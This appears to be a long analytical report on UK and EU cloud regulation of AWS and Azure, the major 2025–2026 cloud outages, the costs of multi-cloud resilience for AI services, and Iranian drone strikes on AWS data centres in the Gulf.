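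Mark Boost, who runs the rival British cloud company Civo, argued that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact and objected to the exclusion of AWS, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, asked for "swift action" if the companies broke their promises. The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* described the decision as part of a recent CMA trend towards negotiated outcomes.

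The CMA's list of promises gives the critics some support, although they compete with Amazon and Microsoft. In September 2025, Microsoft had capped charges for customers using two clouds, in Britain as well as the EU, to match the EU's Data Act. Amazon published its register of exportable data formats because of the same law. So some of what the CMA counted as progress was companies extending to Britain what they already had to do in the EU. The longer switching period and the direct links go further than EU law requires. Because the promises on fees become contract terms, a customer could sue over a breach, though the CMA has no order to enforce.

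The board only partly explained how "the only effective remedy" became unnecessary in eight months. It said that the effect of the promises "remains to be seen" and that customers needed more help to manage applications across clouds. This seems to me more like a decision about where to spend limited staff first than a finding that the problem had gone away.

The CMA's six-month review came on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that Amazon and Microsoft had cut their switching fees, but the CMA wanted both to do more about the remaining barriers to switching and to using several clouds. The same day, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software in its *Proposed decision* (2026). The consultation on that proposal has closed.

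In November the CMA sent cloud developers a questionnaire, with replies due on 3 December. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026), the CMA asks how easily they can switch providers and, in particular, about identity and access management (IAM) and Kubernetes. IAM controls who may do what in a customer's account. Kubernetes, which works on every large cloud, is widely used to run applications across many machines. The choice of topics suggests that the CMA's attention has moved from fees to technical obstacles to switching.

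### How the EU made both clouds gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their users. The law's list of covered services has included cloud computing from the start, but no cloud service had qualified until December 2026.

Companies usually qualify as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act by meeting numerical thresholds, which Kirkwood (2026) lists in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. A company needs annual turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one. Its service must also have had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

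Neither AWS nor Azure met the numerical thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft are easily rich enough, but their clouds' users are hard to count. Cloud companies mostly sell to other companies, and somebody who checks a bank balance on a phone has no account with the cloud that runs the bank's software.

After an investigation, the law also allows the Commission to designate a company that does not meet the numerical thresholds. The Commission must show that the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, that its service is an important gateway between businesses and their users, and that its position is entrenched and durable. It opened such investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, working with the Dutch competition authority.

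The European Commission published its provisional reasoning in June, in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). As evidence of impact, it noted that both companies were already gatekeepers for other services and that their clouds' capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors. Like the CMA, it also found signs of lock-in and high switching costs.

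The final decisions followed on 8 December. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes the two as the largest cloud providers in the EU and as gateways for businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail. It says they have held leading positions for "nearly two decades", which is about right for AWS but too long for Azure, which opened to paying customers only in 2010.

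The Commission gave AI a much larger role than the CMA had. In June it called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and found that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. Eleven months earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited part in customers' choices. Both findings could have been right when they were made, since the CMA expected AI to become more important. The December announcement is more cautious and says only that large investments in AI reinforce existing dependence.

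### Which duties fit a cloud

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until June 2027. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches, according to 张 and 张 (2026) in *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

Lawmakers wrote most of the duties with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind, and Kirkwood finds few that suit a cloud. The two that do are in Articles 6(9) and 6(6). Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time data portability, so a customer could keep copying its data to another provider. Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software and services they reach through its platform. Kirkwood suggests that the Commission could use Article 6(6) to separate a cloud from the other software its owner sells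 with it. That would come close to addressing the CMA's concern about Microsoft, but it wouldn't set a rule on what Microsoft may charge Amazon for a Windows licence.

A Commission official named two more duties, according to a summary of press reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). A gatekeeper must not use information from services that run on its cloud to compete with the companies that own them. This could be the most valuable duty for AI developers, because Amazon and Microsoft both build their own models. A gatekeeper also must not impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on customers who end their contracts.

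None of this specifies how well a provider must guard a customer's data or how quickly it must recover from a failure. The CMA said explicitly that setting the right level of resilience for the market is the government's job. Better compatibility can still improve resilience, but only for customers who prepare. A right to move within 180 days was no use during Microsoft's three-day outage in November 2026, whereas a business that already had a working copy on another cloud could have switched to it. Cheap transfers between two clouds in daily use therefore probably matter more for resilience than being able to leave one for free.

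### The objections

Amazon says the decision is wrong on the facts and the law, and will appeal to the EU courts. An appeal doesn't suspend the duties unless a court orders it. Amazon's main argument, made in *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness*, is that a cloud isn't a gateway between businesses and their customers. An app store decides which apps a phone's owner sees, and can take a share of each sale. AWS runs a shop's website but doesn't stand between the shop and its shoppers in that way.

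The argument that a cloud is not a gateway has some merit, and it helps explain why so few of the duties fit clouds. It is weaker as an argument against any designation, because the law lists cloud computing among the services it covers, and that entry would have no purpose if a cloud could never be a gateway.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, criticised the method instead. Its *EU's Designation of AWS and Azure as Core Platform Services* (2026) argues that nearly every other designated service met the user thresholds and that the Commission fell back on more subjective criteria to designate these two. The law allows the qualitative route, so using it isn't an abuse in itself. But it leaves more to the Commission's judgement, and the courts will probably spend much of the appeal on whether the evidence of dependence is good enough.

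Amazon also warns that the decision will deter investment in European data centres. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from CSIS, another American think tank, predicts a slower build-out because the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act would place contradictory obligations on the same companies. The Commission regards the two laws as complementary.

Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google, and says that ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and of Gemini, Google's AI model, risks distorting competition. The omission is easy to defend on the figures from the British case, since Google's share of infrastructure in 2024 was a fraction of either leader's. But Google has grown quickly since, and the Commission's own emphasis on AI makes the omission harder to justify. If AI tools determine which cloud a business buys, a company with a leading model and its own chips is an obvious candidate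 for inclusion.

The Commission is still running a third investigation, opened on the same day as the other two, into whether the law's duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. In July 2026 it held expert meetings for this investigation on compatibility, financial conditions and other contract terms, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. The timetable in Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* allows 18 months, which would end the investigation in May 2027, weeks before Amazon and Microsoft must comply. The two companies may therefore have to design their compliance before they know whether the duties will change. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, has said that requirements on compatibility may come later.

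### The Data Act and the end of switching charges

The EU's Data Act, a separate law, applies to cloud providers of every size, including neoclouds and Google. It already requires them to help customers switch and to charge no more than the switch costs them. From January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) distinguishes this deadline from the gatekeepers' six-month one. The ban covers egress fees for customers who are leaving. Providers can still charge customers who use two clouds side by side for moving data between them, but no more than the transfer costs the provider.

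How much the ban saves depends on what else a move involves. Suppose an AI developer wants to move a 5-petabyte (5-million-gigabyte) training dataset to another cloud, along with the software that prepares the data and feeds it to the accelerators. Its old provider charges 5 cents per gigabyte for egress, storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, and an engineer costs $30,000 a month. The work takes six engineers four months, and for two of those months the developer pays to store the data in both clouds.

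| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fee | 5,000,000 × $0.05 | $250,000 |
| Engineers | 6 × 4 × $30,000 | $720,000 |
| Second copy of the data | 5,000,000 × $0.02 × 2 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $1,170,000 |

Abolishing the fee would cut this developer's cost of moving by about 21%. The engineers spend their time rewriting the programs that read the data, recreating the access rules, checking that every file arrived intact and tuning the new system until the accelerators no longer have to wait for data.

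The fee's share of the total depends heavily on the job. If the developer moved only an archive that no program was using, it might need one engineer for a month and one month of double storage. The total would be $380,000, and the fee would be two-thirds of it. If the developer was also changing from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's GPUs, it might need ten engineers for six months, and the fee would fall to 11% of $2.25 million.

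The length of the free period matters too. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, 5 petabytes would take 46 days to transfer at full speed and 93 days at half speed. The slower transfer would have exceeded the old limits of 60 days at Microsoft and 90 days at Amazon, but it fits within the 180 days that British customers now have.

In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Luke Hogg and Sophia Bulla (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, go further than these figures justify. They call abolishing egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to tackle the way large providers bundle their products. Their view is mostly right for the developer with six engineers but wrong for the owner of the archive, since the CMA had found that customers with a lot of stored data were among those the fees hurt most.

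Engineering costs may fall without any new law. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree", and they are well suited to rewriting a program from one documented interface to another. They help less with contractual barriers. The Data Act's ban on switching charges doesn't cover penalties for ending a contract early. If the developer in the example still owed its old provider $10 million under a committed-spend agreement, the debt would be 40 times the egress fee. The Digital Markets Act's limit on disproportionate termination conditions might reduce such a bill from June 2027, but only for customers of AWS and Azure.

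## Three software faults that spread worldwide

Between October 2025 and November 2026, faults in the software of Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft caused three outages that spread far beyond the machines where they started. None was caused by an attack, and customers couldn't repair the faults because only the provider could change the software. A customer can take months to change its cloud provider, but in an outage it has only minutes to act, and its options depend on what else has failed.

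Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies' own accounts. These are detailed, but companies have a reason to make their own failures look like bad luck. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any event with broad impact that disables a significant share of a service, and to keeping it online for at least five years. Cloudflare published its account on the day of its outage. Microsoft put its preliminary report on a site for customers' administrators, and Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) draws on a copy the magazine obtained.

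### Amazon: an empty address record

Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can respond. DynamoDB is a database service that AWS customers use directly and many other AWS services rely on. Its addresses change constantly as machines fail or AWS adds new ones, so AWS automates the DNS updates. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans, each running in a different availability zone so that the work continues if a zone fails.

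Late on 19 October 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, two Enactors collided:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
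4. The second Enactor began its routine deletion of old plans, and deleted the one that had just come into force. This removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. AWS had added the extra Enactors for reliability, but this failure came from the way they interacted and couldn't have happened with only one.

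New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes, and customers could connect again after just under three hours. But the event lasted 14 and a half hours, because other services had fallen behind during the outage.

The service that rents out virtual machines was the worst affected. Its management software holds a "lease" on each physical server and must check in with the server every few minutes to keep it. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases lapsed during the outage, and the software won't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the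 software, which cleared the queue by 5:28 a.m.

That caused a second backlog, of network settings. New machines started but had no working connections, so AWS's automatic health checks marked them as faulty. The checks kept removing machines and putting them back, and sometimes removed healthy ones too, until engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Some customers' data warehouses weren't working again until the next morning.

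The outage was only partly contained within the region. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, as AWS had designed them to. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia arrived late. Some kinds of sign-in, however, also stopped working in other regions. In every region, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half because a defect made Redshift check their identities through a system in Virginia.

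AWS doesn't name the affected customers, including AI companies. Its timeline suggests that a chatbot could have kept running if it didn't use DynamoDB and already had enough servers. A chatbot that adds servers each morning as its users wake up would probably have run short of capacity, because AWS couldn't reliably start new machines until after 1:30 p.m. Eastern time.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the collision. It also promised a limit on how much capacity failed health checks can remove, new tests for recovering the lease software, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. These measures address this particular chain of events, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a July 2024 outage in which a different internal component degraded at least six other services in the same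 region. AWS's report on a December 2021 outage there describes an internal network that carried monitoring, DNS, authorisation and part of the control plane (AWS, 2021). InfoQ (2025) calls Northern Virginia AWS's most popular region and reports that the October outage prompted engineers to debate using several regions or leaving the public cloud altogether.

### Cloudflare: one file on every machine

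To filter out hostile traffic, Cloudflare has to distinguish people from automated programs. A machine learning model scores each request using a list of traits, or "features". Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file containing this list every five minutes and sends it to its entire network.

On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the program that builds the file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant. Before the change it had received one set of columns, and afterwards it received duplicates from a second database. The software that handles customers' traffic had reserved memory for 200 features, and Cloudflare normally used about 60. The new file went over the limit and the software crashed. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubled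 in size, although going from 60 features to over 200 is more than a tripling.)

The file replaced the old one on every machine within minutes. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had produced it. The network recovered and then failed again, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The team suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time.

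Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the file disrupted both. The new version returned errors. The old one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots also blocked real visitors.

Traffic was mostly flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had restored an earlier version of the file. All services were working after just under six hours. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. In a separate analysis, ThousandEyes (2025) used outside measurements to confirm that the errors came from servers and that network connections were working. Since a question to ChatGPT goes through Cloudflare before it reaches OpenAI, the models could have been running normally while users could not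 reach them.

Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page used Cloudflare's own bot check, which had failed. An AI company that wanted to send its traffic around Cloudflare might therefore have been unable to change the setting.

Cloudflare called this its worst outage since 2019 and promised four changes. It would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches to turn off a feature everywhere, stop error reports from overloading its machines, and review how its traffic software handles errors. The first is most relevant here because a machine that rejected the oversized file could have kept using the old one.

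### Microsoft: a defect from July

Microsoft 365 is a suite of office software that includes Exchange Online for email, Teams for chat and meetings, and the AI assistant Copilot. Much of its traffic enters through gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix made specially for these servers. Under heavy load, the fix caused tasks inside a Windows process to wait for one another until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. According to Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), the company had tested mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

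Three conditions coincided on 12 November. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work if the load was spread evenly. Teams had moved its traffic onto the same gateway 15 hours earlier, and North America was reaching its busiest time of day. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, attributes it to planned maintenance and describes the combination of all three conditions as within normal operating limits, which makes it harder to treat the outage as a freak coincidence.

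When servers stopped responding, Microsoft's automatic systems redirected their users to healthy servers, which then had more work and hit the same defect. In under two hours, over 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If traffic had been spread evenly, each server in the remaining fifth would have faced five times its usual load. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units, grouped by region, with barriers meant to contain such failures. The barriers didn't work, and the preliminary report attributes this to "a separate issue" that it doesn't identify.

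Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs so that services can move from one to the other. Teams and several other services moved off the failing gateway and recovered early, but Exchange Online was too large to move. The ability to move had also contributed to the outage, because Teams had brought its extra traffic to the failing gateway by switching from the other one.

Engineers spent hours on restarts and other fixes that didn't work. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back, and Microsoft had designed its automated recovery for smaller failures. Engineers couldn't quickly undo the July change with their usual tools, so they had to write an update that restored the old code, which they began installing 15 hours into the outage. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes how they brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia and the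 Pacific, then Europe. The main impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft then cleared the remaining email and closed the incident early on 14 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultant's summary of the final report.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the outage hit 74 countries. Accounts differ on how badly it affected Copilot. Microsoft's preliminary report describes trouble in the parts of Copilot that use Exchange Online, while *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reported that many customers couldn't access Copilot at all. Both may be true, since the severity varied by region and over time. An office assistant that can't read its user's email or calendar is of limited use even if its model is working.

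According to early reports, no email had been lost, but Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays the final report's admission that some messages to inactive consumer mailboxes had been returned to their senders. The outage also weakened Microsoft's protection against intruders. The tool that removes malicious emails after delivery was slow because it lacked current information about threats, and some users who clicked on a link may have seen an option to skip the safety check.

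Microsoft restored the old code and promised to improve its automatic outage notices by the end of 2026, because the first notice had reached customers about 20 minutes late. 365Fanatic reports that the remaining work will continue into 2027 and that some of it has no date.

### Common-cause failure

Microsoft's outage was a common-cause failure. Its gateway servers were separate machines in many countries, but one fault could disable them all because they ran the same July fix. The load from redirected traffic then made them fail one after another. Spare servers protect against a broken machine, but these had the same defect as the machines they were replacing.

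A small calculation shows how much a shared part matters. Suppose two services are each down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year, and their failures are independent. The chance that both are down at a given moment is the product of the two chances:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so both services are down together for about 32 seconds a year. A customer that can use either one has almost no downtime.

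Now suppose that both also rely on one component, such as a DNS record or a sign-in system, that is down 0.01% of the time. If c is the component's downtime and p is each service's own, then:

Chance that both are down = c + (1 − c) × p²

With c = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, this comes to about 0.000101, or 53 minutes a year. Although the shared component is down only a tenth as much as either service, it multiplies their joint downtime by about 100. Including its failures in each service's 0.1%, rather than adding them to it, changes the result by only six seconds a year.

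Halving both services' own downtime would cut their joint downtime by 24 seconds a year, while halving the shared component's downtime would cut it by 26 minutes. Adding a third service would save only about half a minute, and further backups would save very little, because they would rely on the component too. The second service is still worth having, because it cuts the customer's downtime from nearly nine hours a year to under one.

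In practice, c is hard to determine. AWS had three Enactors in three zones, but all three wrote to the same record, so counting copies would have made the system look safer than it was. Cloudflare's two versions of its traffic software also read the same file. Installing changes in stages helps with faults that show up quickly. Microsoft installed its July fix in stages, but the defect appeared only under a load that didn't arrive until November.

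### Are large providers safer?

Defenders of concentration often argue that large providers fail less often than small ones because they can afford specialist engineers, spare buildings and overnight staff. A firm that moves its email from a server in its office to Microsoft probably reduces its own risk, perhaps by a lot.

The public figures support this defence less than one might expect. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* estimates that customers lost about 276 billion of 58.32 trillion user minutes in the first quarter of 2026, or 0.47%. (The article prints 0.00474%, which does not match its own totals.) The loss averages about ten hours for each of the 450 million paid seats. A competent small provider might well match that, though a fair comparison would need equally careful records from small providers.

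An average also doesn't distinguish between many small failures and one large one. Most of Microsoft's failures are partial. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* describes two from January 2026. A configuration change disrupted Copilot in North America for 42 minutes, and a power interruption affected one Azure region in Washington state for several hours. The November outage, by contrast, hit most Exchange Online users at once. If every paid seat had lost the full 23 hours and 50 minutes, the total would have been about 640 billion user minutes, more than twice the loss for the first quarter. The real figure must be lower, since many people kept some access.

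Suppose 100 businesses can either each use a different small provider or all use the same large one. Each small provider is down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The large one is down only 0.1% of the time, but when it is, all 100 businesses lose service at once.

| | 100 small providers | One large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime for each business | 44 hours a year | 9 hours a year |
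| Average number of businesses down at once | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Time with ten or more businesses down together | Under a hundredth of a second a year | 9 hours a year |

Every business in this example is better off with the large provider, and the total loss of working time falls by four-fifths. But the chance of a mass failure within a few years rises from almost zero to near certainty. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the businesses do. If they are accountants, the total hours lost probably matter most. If they are hospitals, ambulances can go elsewhere when one hospital's records are down, but not when every hospital's records fail in the same hour. AI services are more like the hospitals if people use one chatbot as the backup for another.

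A business choosing a provider mainly considers its own nine hours. It has little reason to pay to keep the other 99 businesses able to stand in for one another, so a market can end up in this position without anyone making a mistake.

The example is unfair to large providers in two ways. Many small providers aren't independent, because they rent servers from a hyperscaler or route their traffic through Cloudflare. If all 100 relied on one component that was down 0.01% of the time, they would fail together for 53 minutes a year. Large providers also don't have to fail everywhere at once. Amazon confined most of the damage in October 2025 to one region, and working barriers might have done the same for Microsoft. A provider that kept its regions separate could offer both low average downtime and a low risk of mass failure. The argument from scale is therefore right that large providers fail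 less on average, but it doesn't account for how much software their regions share.

### What a second cloud buys

The best evidence for using two clouds is that Amazon's and Microsoft's outages happened at different times. Nine days after Amazon's outage, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the outage affected at least one airline, an airport and a telecoms company, and Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) lists it as lasting from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC. An AI service able to run fully on either cloud could have stayed up through both.

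A second region in the same cloud is cheaper, and it would have been enough for many customers in October 2025, but it protects less well against faults in software that the regions share. On 30 September 2026, for example, customers in several Azure regions had trouble managing their network gateways for nearly six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*.

A second cloud is useful only if the model is available there. A developer with its own weights can copy them, but if one cloud uses Google's TPUs and the other Nvidia's GPUs, its engineers must adapt and tune the software for both, and deal with the other technical differences that make switching expensive. A business that rents a hosted model can use it only on clouds where the developer sells it. A direct account with Anthropic may be a poor backup for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, since both can run in Amazon's data centres.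 Falling back on a different model avoids this, but the business has to test its prompts on that model beforehand, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour.

The second cloud must also hold the data. A chatbot can answer a general question with only its weights, but it needs the chat history to continue a conversation and the company's documents to answer questions about them. Copies at distant sites usually lag slightly behind the original. If the first cloud fails before the latest changes reach the second, the chatbot will work from old records, and somebody must later reconcile the two versions. Keeping copies far apart also protects the data if a data centre is physically destroyed, which software repairs can't reverse.

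Accelerators are the most expensive part. The October outage showed why a customer shouldn't count on renting spares after something fails, since AWS couldn't start new machines for hours. The second cloud might be working normally and still run short, because thousands of other customers would be asking for machines at the same moment. Reliable spares therefore have to be rented already, and preferably running. Suppose a chatbot needs 1,000 accelerators at its busiest, and each costs $2 an hour:

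| Arrangement | Accelerators rented | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud, no spares | 1,000 | None |
| Two clouds, either able to carry everything | 2,000 | $17.5 million |
| Three clouds, any two able to carry everything | 1,500 | $8.8 million |
| Two clouds, with a smaller model in an outage that needs 60% of the computing | 1,200 | $3.5 million |

If the second cloud cuts downtime from 8.8 hours a year to 53 minutes, as in the earlier calculation, full duplication costs about $2.2 million for each hour of outage avoided. The developer of a very popular chatbot might pay that, but most businesses wouldn't. The smaller model costs under $450,000 for each hour avoided, and for many users a weaker answer is far better than none. Spares can also cost less than the table shows, because the developer can use them for training or other work it is willing to interrupt.

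Both clouds also need separate routes to the user. An AI company with servers in six clouds will still go offline with Cloudflare if every request goes through Cloudflare first. The same applies to a shared sign-in system, or to the program that decides which cloud should receive each request. That program also has to detect partial failures. During the October outage, AWS's support site successfully moved to another region, but an account system began returning invalid responses and locked out legitimate customers. AWS had prepared for that system to fail to respond, but not for it to return wrong responses.

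An unplanned backup can also be less secure than the service it replaces. After the Cloudflare outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around the outage, including who had approved emergency changes to DNS or routing, and whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened new accounts with other suppliers. A company that sends traffic around Cloudflare also loses Cloudflare's filtering of hostile requests, unless it has arranged a substitute, and it may forget to reverse the change after the outage.

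## The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Engineers fixed the worst of those three software faults within about a day, and nearly all the customers' data survived. In March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Stack, a technology news site, said this appeared to be the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's data centre. Six months later, AWS said it couldn't recover some of the data.

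### What the strikes destroyed

AWS has three availability zones in the UAE. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one of them and started a fire, according to AWS status updates reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). The fire brigade cut the power, including the generators, while it fought the fire. AWS routed most services away from the zone and said that customers who ran their software across several zones were unaffected.

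About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. Customers could no longer start virtual machines anywhere in the region. The file store S3 and the database DynamoDB returned errors at high rates, and many other services failed because they depend on them. IsDown's list of affected services includes SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models. In Bahrain, a drone that landed near a data centre disabled one zone.

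AWS described the first failure as "a localized power issue" and took nearly 36 hours to attribute the damage to drones. It recommended early on that customers use other regions, but those who thought the problem was a power cut had less reason to hurry.

The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting damaged more equipment. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with others affected. Large data centres hold far more racks, so flooding and failed cooling may have done more harm than the impact.

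Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem among the businesses that had outages. The condition of the two regions then diverged:

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Two of three zones out of action | One zone out of action |
| 26 March | No real change | Customers of one database company can't modify their databases |
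| 1 April | No real change | That company's databases stop working |
| 30 April | AWS expects repairs to take months | AWS expects repairs to take months |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in the first zone | AWS gives up on all data held only in the region |

The database company is MongoDB, whose service runs on AWS. The Bahrain entries for 26 March and 1 April come from its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On 3 September, MongoDB marked the incident "resolved" to tidy its status page, but said in the same notice that the problem was continuing.

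As of September, AWS was still trying to recover the rest of the UAE region and replace damaged equipment there. It plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS says most customers had re-established themselves elsewhere by September. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* notes that AWS hasn't said how many customers permanently lost data, or how much they lost.

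Iran's Revolutionary Guard also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles on 21 July. Drecksler (2026), in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, reports Bloomberg's finding that satellite images show damage at two sites but not its severity. The region was already offline, so the extra harm to customers may have been small, unless the missiles destroyed disks that AWS could otherwise have read.

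### Why one surviving zone wasn't enough

AWS designed S3 to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 did so on 1 March. A simplified example shows why losing a second zone was much worse. Suppose a storage service splits each file into halves, A and B. It stores A in the first zone, B in the second, and a combination of the two in the third. A computer can use the combination and either half to work out the other half. The service can therefore rebuild the file from any two zones, but not from one.

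This takes 1.5 times the file's original size in storage. To survive the loss of two zones, the service would need a full copy in each of the three zones, or three times the original size. The same ratio applies to computing capacity. The chatbot in the earlier example could lose one of three clouds if it rented 1,500 accelerators, but would need 3,000 to survive the loss of two. Preparing for a second loss therefore doubles the bill, and fires and power cuts are very unlikely to cause one.

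By 3 March, AWS had partly restored S3 by changing the software so that customers could store new files and read them back. Full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged zones.

Many databases keep three copies of their data and accept a change only if a majority of the copies can confirm it. When two copies vanish, there is no way to tell from the third whether they were destroyed or merely cut off. If both sides kept accepting changes while cut off from each other, the database would end up with two conflicting versions, so the third copy stops taking changes even though its data is intact. MongoDB suggested adding copies in another region, which would restore a majority.

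Zones protect well against accidents, which are mostly independent of one another, but the strikes in a deliberate attack are not independent. Because a region's zones are close together, drones that can reach one can probably reach them all, and the attacker's reason for hitting the first usually applies to the others. AWS acknowledged in September that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

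### Leaving the region

AWS's advice became more urgent as the zones failed. On the first day it suggested restoring from backups in an unaffected zone or another region. A customer who chose the zone that failed next would have had to start again. By 3 March AWS was strongly recommending that all customers with workloads in the Middle East move them to the United States, Europe or Asia, restore from backups held there and redirect users' traffic.

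The damage made leaving harder by disrupting AWS's control panel and command-line tools, which customers needed to copy their data out. AWS therefore prioritised restoring the tools for backup and migration. In Bahrain, customers had a little over three weeks between the first damage and MongoDB's report that it could no longer modify databases there. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed could have moved about 2.6 petabytes in that time, roughly half of the training dataset in the earlier example of switching clouds.

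Data-residency rules prevented some customers, such as government agencies, banks and hospitals, from moving their data out of the country. Christian describes their position as "lose-lose", since they could either break the law or wait for repairs to buildings in a war zone. A second copy with another provider in the same country would satisfy such a rule but offer limited protection from the same enemy. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the Revolutionary Guard had threatened Microsoft, Google and Apple as well as Amazon.

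Governments can relax these rules. Ukraine changed its law to allow government data to be stored in clouds abroad shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Christian expects other governments may have to allow foreign backups too. The timing of an exemption matters more than its wording, because one granted after a data centre has burned helps only customers whose data can still be recovered.

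### Who bears the loss

Under AWS's published terms, customers bear most of the loss. AWS has long promised 99.99% availability for virtual machines across a region each month, which allows about four minutes of downtime. If it misses the target, the customer gets a bill credit, rising to the whole month's charge when availability falls below 95%. The promise excludes failures caused by events outside AWS's reasonable control. The standard customer agreement has a similar force majeure clause that names war and terrorism.

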